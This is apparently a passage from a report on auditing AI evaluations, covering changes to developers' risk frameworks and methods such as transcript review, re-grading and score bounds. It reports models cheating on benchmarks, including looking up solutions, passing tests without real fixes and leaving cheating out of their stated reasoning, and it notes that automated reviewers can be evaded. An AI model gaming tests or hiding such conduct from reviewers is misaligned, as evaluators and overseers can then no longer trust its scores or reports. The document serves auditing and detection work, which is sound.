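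In three of these four cases, the company was uncertain and chose the stricter category, which is hard to describe as gaming. But companies chose to publicise these cases, and a developer that tested weakly and stayed below a capability threshold would have had little to announce.

### Moving the line

A developer that writes its own framework can also change what the levels mean. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It said that two thresholds were clearer and that it would handle persuasion in other ways, including usage policies and misuse investigations. Dropping the lower levels changed little, since they carried few duties. The change for persuasion matters more because later models can no longer be rated High in that category, however persuasive they are.

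The same revision lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A system would then stay in the same category but face weaker requirements. OpenAI promised to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce it publicly.

Anthropic made a larger change of this second kind in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the earlier commitment to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. This argument is serious and would hold whether or not Anthropic also benefited commercially, but readers can't use it to determine whether a given model would have triggered a pause under the old policy.

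A developer that changes its definitions of capability levels could classify each new model under both the old and the new definitions for a time, much as Epoch AI kept the first version of its mathematics test available after correcting it. If a model were High under the old definition and below High under the new one, readers would know that the change in definition had lowered its classification, and they could judge the reasons for the change.

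## Audits: how selection and reclassification are detected

A company that classifies its own AI's outputs may misclassify some, by mistake or on purpose, and readers can seldom tell from the published total. Auditors have five main ways to check such a score.

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript review | Full records of the runs | Passes obtained by cheating | Withheld runs; answers memorised in training |
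| Re-grading | Raw outputs and the grading rule | Wrong or slanted labels | Outputs already removed; errors that both graders make |
| Recomputation | Counts of kept and excluded outputs | The largest effect the exclusions could have | Relabelling; discarded runs that nobody counted |
| Statistical signs | Published figures, preferably many | Patterns worth investigating | The reason for the pattern |
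| Registration and logs | A plan fixed before testing | Later changes to runs, items or rules | Secret tests before the plan |

### Transcript review

A transcript records an agent's messages, tool use and results in one run. Reading it can reveal that a pass came from a copied solution. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses language models to review transcripts because it had too many for people to read.

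CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which each reviewer gets the transcript, the original grade, the intended solution and a rubric. The rubric lists the known kinds of cheating on the benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and includes an "other" category for new kinds. For each kind it detects, the reviewer gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also flag cheating that led directly to a pass. CAISI averages the confidence scores of three reviewers and reports detections that average at least 5.

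CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the team deliberately began with over-eager reviewers, because weeding out false alarms is easier than finding cases that every reviewer missed. The team learned which rules were unclear from disagreements between reviewers. False alarms fell once the reviewers knew the intended solution.

People then checked every successful case before CAISI reported it. This step matters because successful cheating is rare. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain it, and an automated reviewer catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 27 real cases and about 100 transcripts without successful cheating, so only about a fifth of its flags would be correct.

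Hamin and Edelman, who wrote CAISI's overview of the results, give these rates as lower bounds.

| Benchmark | How the model passed | Share of all logs | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found a solution online | 0.3% | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code | 0.1% | o3 (2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without a real fix | 0.2% | o4-mini (5) |
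| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% | Several |

The averages combine models with different rates. All five cases in the third row came from o4-mini, affecting 1.0% of its 498 runs and none of the other four models' runs. Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that all 14 models in one analysis tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded.

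The reviewers don't have to decide whether a model knew it was breaking a rule. CAISI's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intention is what matters for measurement, because passing a test in an unintended way may not demonstrate the skill it was meant to measure.

### From 41.5% to 26.1% on Cybench

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Every Model Cheats*, a study by the security company dreadnode. They gave 22 models the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles, with web access and, in the baseline condition, no rule against looking up solutions. The models passed 210 of 506 runs, or 41.5%. The auditors found signs of cheating in 78 of these passes, leaving 132 clean passes, or 26.1% of all runs.

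The audit had four stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript, and a program searched it for suspicious commands and web queries. Claude then reviewed the cases that only the program had flagged, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The program was added because Claude tended to miss cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. The reviewer's accuracy was not measured on a separate sample beforehand. Any case that both Claude and the program missed was automatically classified as clean.

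The 78 cases are 15.4% of all runs, about 50 times CAISI's rate for the same benchmark. Newer models and built-in search tools probably explain part of the difference. The lack of a rule against looking up solutions can't explain it, because CAISI's prompts didn't have one either. Kouremetis and colleagues also define cheating more broadly than CAISI. They count a search for the name of a puzzle or its competition even if it turns up nothing useful, so a model that then solves the puzzle honestly still gets a "cheated pass". They attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating, but some of the 78 passes probably didn't depend on it.

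The 26.1% is also a poor estimate of what the models can do. When the prompt threatened automatic failure for cheating, the same 22 models had 174 clean passes, or 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes and 11 cheated ones to 14 clean ones and no cheating. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues advise against interpreting differences of four puzzles or fewer. Still, the overall rise suggests that some models had looked up solutions to puzzles they could solve on their own.

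As with METR's three treatments of cheating runs, the score depends on how the suspect runs are handled. Discarding the 78 cheated passes gives 30.8% (132/428). Also discarding the 89 failed runs that contained cheating raises the score to 38.9% (132/339). If an auditor reports only that "cheating runs were removed", readers can't tell which of these two scores they are seeing, a difference of 8 points.

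The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found attempted cheating in every model it checked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the team tested its automated reviewer on cases people had already found, to estimate how many it missed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. In the dreadnode study, the same model attempted to cheat in 56.5% of baseline runs and 8.7% of runs with the strict warning, so a cheating rate is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks and instructions used.

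Asking a model about its behavior can't replace reading what it did. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

Some cheating is easier to recognise across many transcripts than in one. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues group similar transcripts and have an AI agent search the groups. They applied this to the top entry on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. The developer's software gave the model a file of notes, which for two tasks clearly contained the exact answers. When the researchers replaced every result where the model referred to the notes with the result from the next-best entry using the same model, the score fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and the entry dropped to 14th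 place. The adjusted score may be too low, because this method treats every use of the notes as improper.

### Grading the outputs again

Even if every pass is genuine, the grader may have put outputs in the wrong categories. To check this, an auditor can give a sample of the outputs to another grader who doesn't know which system produced each one or which label the first grader gave it.

| | Second grader: correct | Second grader: wrong |
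|---|---|---|
| **Developer: correct** | 300 | 28 |
| **Developer: wrong** | 4 | 168 |

The two graders agree on 468 of the 500 outputs (93.6%), but 28 of the 32 disagreements favour the developer. Under the second grader, the developer's score falls from 65.6% to 60.8%. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 50,000 samples. The imbalance cannot be detected from the agreement rate alone, which would also be 93.6% if the disagreements had split evenly and left the score unchanged.

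A one-sided split can still be innocent, because the second grader may be stricter. To test this, the auditor can mix in outputs from rival systems. If the second grader overturns about as many of the rivals' correct labels, the developer has probably applied a lenient rule to everyone. Honest corrections can also go mostly in one direction. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoring bug in one of METR's test suites that had lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%.

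Agreement rates are especially misleading for rare categories. If 5 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, a reviewer who never flags anything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected if the two graders assigned their labels independently:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The reviewer who never flags anything has a kappa of 0, but the graders in the table have a kappa of 0.86, which most researchers would call high. Kappa therefore doesn't detect a slant, so an auditor also needs to look at the direction of the disagreements.

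An audit's sample also determines which errors it can detect. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which tests whether agents take unauthorised steps, had three language models separately re-examine 86 of its 1,680 runs. All 86 had already been labelled as violations. The models' majority label, followed by a review of 25 cases that included the main disagreements, supported the original finding in 83. This check could detect runs wrongly labelled as violations, but not violations that had been missed. Adding a random sample of the other 1,594 runs would have covered both.

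### Putting limits on a score

An auditor who cannot see the excluded outputs can still calculate how much they could matter. Suppose a developer planned $n$ outputs, counted some of them and excluded $x$. If $c$ of the counted outputs are successes, counting every excluded output first as a failure and then as a success gives

$$\frac{c}{n} \le \text{full score} \le \frac{c+x}{n}$$

The same calculation gave the earlier range for OpenAI's 477 tasks, and it works for any score that is a simple share. The range is $x/n$ wide, whatever the reason for the exclusions.

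*Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, reports enough detail to check how much excluding runs could affect its pass rate. Of 800 planned runs, 380 passed, 404 failed, 7 ran out of time, 1 produced a change that the grader could not apply, and 8 never reached grading. Leaving out the last three groups gives a pass rate of 48.5% (380/784). The rate over all 800 runs would be 47.5% if the 16 excluded runs were counted as failures and 49.5% if they were counted as passes, so the exclusions have little effect on the overall result.

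The excluded runs matter more for one of the six configurations, which had 7 of the 8 ungraded runs and 2 of the timeouts. It passed 14 of its 71 counted tasks, for a published score of 19.7%. With all 80 planned tasks in the denominator, its score could be from 17.5% to 28.8%. The auditor should therefore calculate these limits separately for each system.

The upper limit, which counts every excluded task as a pass, is often unrealistic because an agent that ran out of time has usually failed. Calculating how many excluded tasks a system must pass to keep its rank can be more useful. Suppose system A passes 60 of the 90 tasks its developer counted, and system B passes 63 of all 100. A's score on all 100 tasks lies between 60% and 70%, so either system could rank higher. A stays ahead if it passes at least 4 of the 10 excluded tasks, and the auditor may be able to run those.

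Some publishers do part of the audit for the reader. Vals AI's CyberBench leaderboard shows how many tasks a model refused and how many went to a substitute model. Readers can switch to a score that counts the substituted tasks as failures.

### Signs in the published figures

Sometimes an auditor has only the published scores. Suppose a hospital group buys only diagnostic assistants that score at least 80% on a test of 1,000 questions. Among the scores that developers submit, 42 lie within two points of the cut-off, 12 below it and 30 at or above it. If scores were spread evenly across that narrow range, the probability of 30 or more falling at or above the cut-off would be about 0.4%.

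The bunching is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still have an innocent explanation. Developers may keep improving a product until it passes and only then submit it, or scores above 80% might be more common for reasons unrelated to the cut-off. Retesting with new questions would help distinguish these explanations from selection, because real improvements should persist and lucky scores should tend to fall. For agents, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading transcripts that barely passed or failed, and successes that took suspiciously few steps.

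One of the 30 developers just above the cut-off has published two reports.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Outputs counted | 980 | 900 |
| Correct | 745 | 729 |
| Reported accuracy | 76.0% | 81.0% |
| Coverage | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Correct, all questions | 74.5% | 72.9% |

Reported accuracy rose by 5 points while the number of correct answers fell by 16. The developer may have removed wrong answers from the denominator, or the system may have learned to decline questions it would get wrong, which could be an improvement for the hospital.

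A technical fault can have a similar effect. In a pilot experiment reported in *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a length limit cut off 49.6% of the answers, more often when the prompt included extra context. In one condition, reported accuracy was 63.6%, but accuracy on the complete answers was 82.9%. The researchers discarded the pilot because neither figure allowed a fair comparison. Such faults can be hard to notice, as in another of their tests, where the scoring program read 2,000 responses without an error even though the limit had cut off 63.3% of them.

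The hospital's auditor also notices that the developer's September file is labelled "run 8" and finds no record of the other seven runs. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of eight is on average 1.4 points above the system's usual level. If the published 81.0% was the best of eight, the usual level would probably be about 79.6%, just below the cut-off.

Runs also go missing for ordinary reasons. The first seven runs may have crashed or been trials of the software. Kouremetis and colleagues excluded a whole set of runs by Grok 4.20 because the agent had stopped within six messages on 18 of 23 puzzles. They reported the exclusion and the reason, which the hospital's developer failed to do.

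Simple arithmetic can sometimes reveal gaps in a set of transcripts. The example database of Dubois and colleagues has 1,247 transcripts from 4 models and 15 challenges. Since 1,247 is not a multiple of 60, the 60 pairs of model and challenge can't all have the same number of transcripts. The team had filtered out empty and incomplete runs, which may explain the uneven counts.

Even an arbitrary stopping point can bias a score. An automatic stop rule interrupted the tests in *Harness or Model?* after 454 graded runs. At that point, the four leading configurations scored about 5 points higher than they did at the end, and the weakest scored 10.3%, compared with 19.7% at the end. A developer who could choose when to stop could have published the higher scores without changing any results.

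### Records made before and during the test

A developer can make later changes visible by registering a test before running it. For each external test, *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) recorded the system, the commands for its competitors, the data files, the scoring program and the hypotheses before producing any output, then ran the test once. It also recorded a hash of each file, a short string that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. After finding a flaw in its measurements, the study added a dated amendment to the plan for its third test before reading any of that test's answers or scores.

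A plan can disclose work done before it was frozen. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports that 3 of the 13 training runs in one experiment took place before its authors froze the plan and 10 afterwards, so readers can treat the two groups differently.

A hash shows that a file is unchanged but not when someone created it. To establish a date, the developer has to deposit the hash with an independent service. Registration also doesn't stop a developer from testing ten versions in private and registering only the best. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) says that authors must report every registered analysis and every deviation, and warns that many registered studies may never be published. An auditor can look for these missing studies if the register is public.

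The plan is more useful with full logs of the evaluation. According to Kirgis and colleagues, these should include everything the agent received, each step it took, its final answer, and the grader's input, rubric and decision. Records for individual questions also allow further tests, such as Moon's check for inconsistent abstentions.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (November 2026), Ganhotra proposed a general rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests assume, what steps they took against leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, developers would also publish a score on those alone. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks, such as the one on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without describing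 the tasks or how it checked them.

Publishing the second score alongside the first would let readers see how much the cleaning changed the result. This matters because cleaning a benchmark can introduce its own bias, especially if the reviewers looked only at failed tasks. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing the findings of its SWE-bench audits without the labels for individual tasks, which outsiders would need to calculate such a score. But these disclosures mostly describe the benchmark. A developer could make all of them and still publish only the best of eight runs, so it would also need to disclose the number of runs.

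### The costs of an audit

Transcripts from real use can contain personal information. Removing names may not be enough. Stein and colleagues warn that someone with a large collection of transcripts could work out which requests came from the same person. Access controls reduce that risk but limit who can repeat the audit.

Publishing transcripts of a test can spoil it, since future models may find the answers online or learn them in training. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and giving out solutions only on request. The developer shouldn't know in advance which tasks will be in the subset, or it could take more care with those.

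Reviewers also take time and make mistakes. The dreadnode study produced about 168,000 messages, which would take one person about 467 hours to read at ten seconds each. Language models are faster, but several reviewers can share a blind spot, and a developer who knows how a reviewer works may be able to evade it. When Stein and colleagues attacked their own system with full knowledge of its design, its average precision at finding planted misuse fell from 0.10 to 0.01. The test was deliberately hard, but the drop is a reason not to publish every detail of a detection method.

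Auditors' reliance on the developer for logs is the hardest problem to solve. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating. A log can also be accurate but incomplete. *CascadeLedger* (2026) tested an audit method for systems that pass requests between several language models. Checking a single log detected 99.8% of the faults recorded in it, but none of the cases where the system used information without logging it. A second check detected 99.8% of these unlogged cases. Where no such check exists, an auditor can rerun a random part of the test on its own machines, which requires access to the same version of the model but not to the developer's records.
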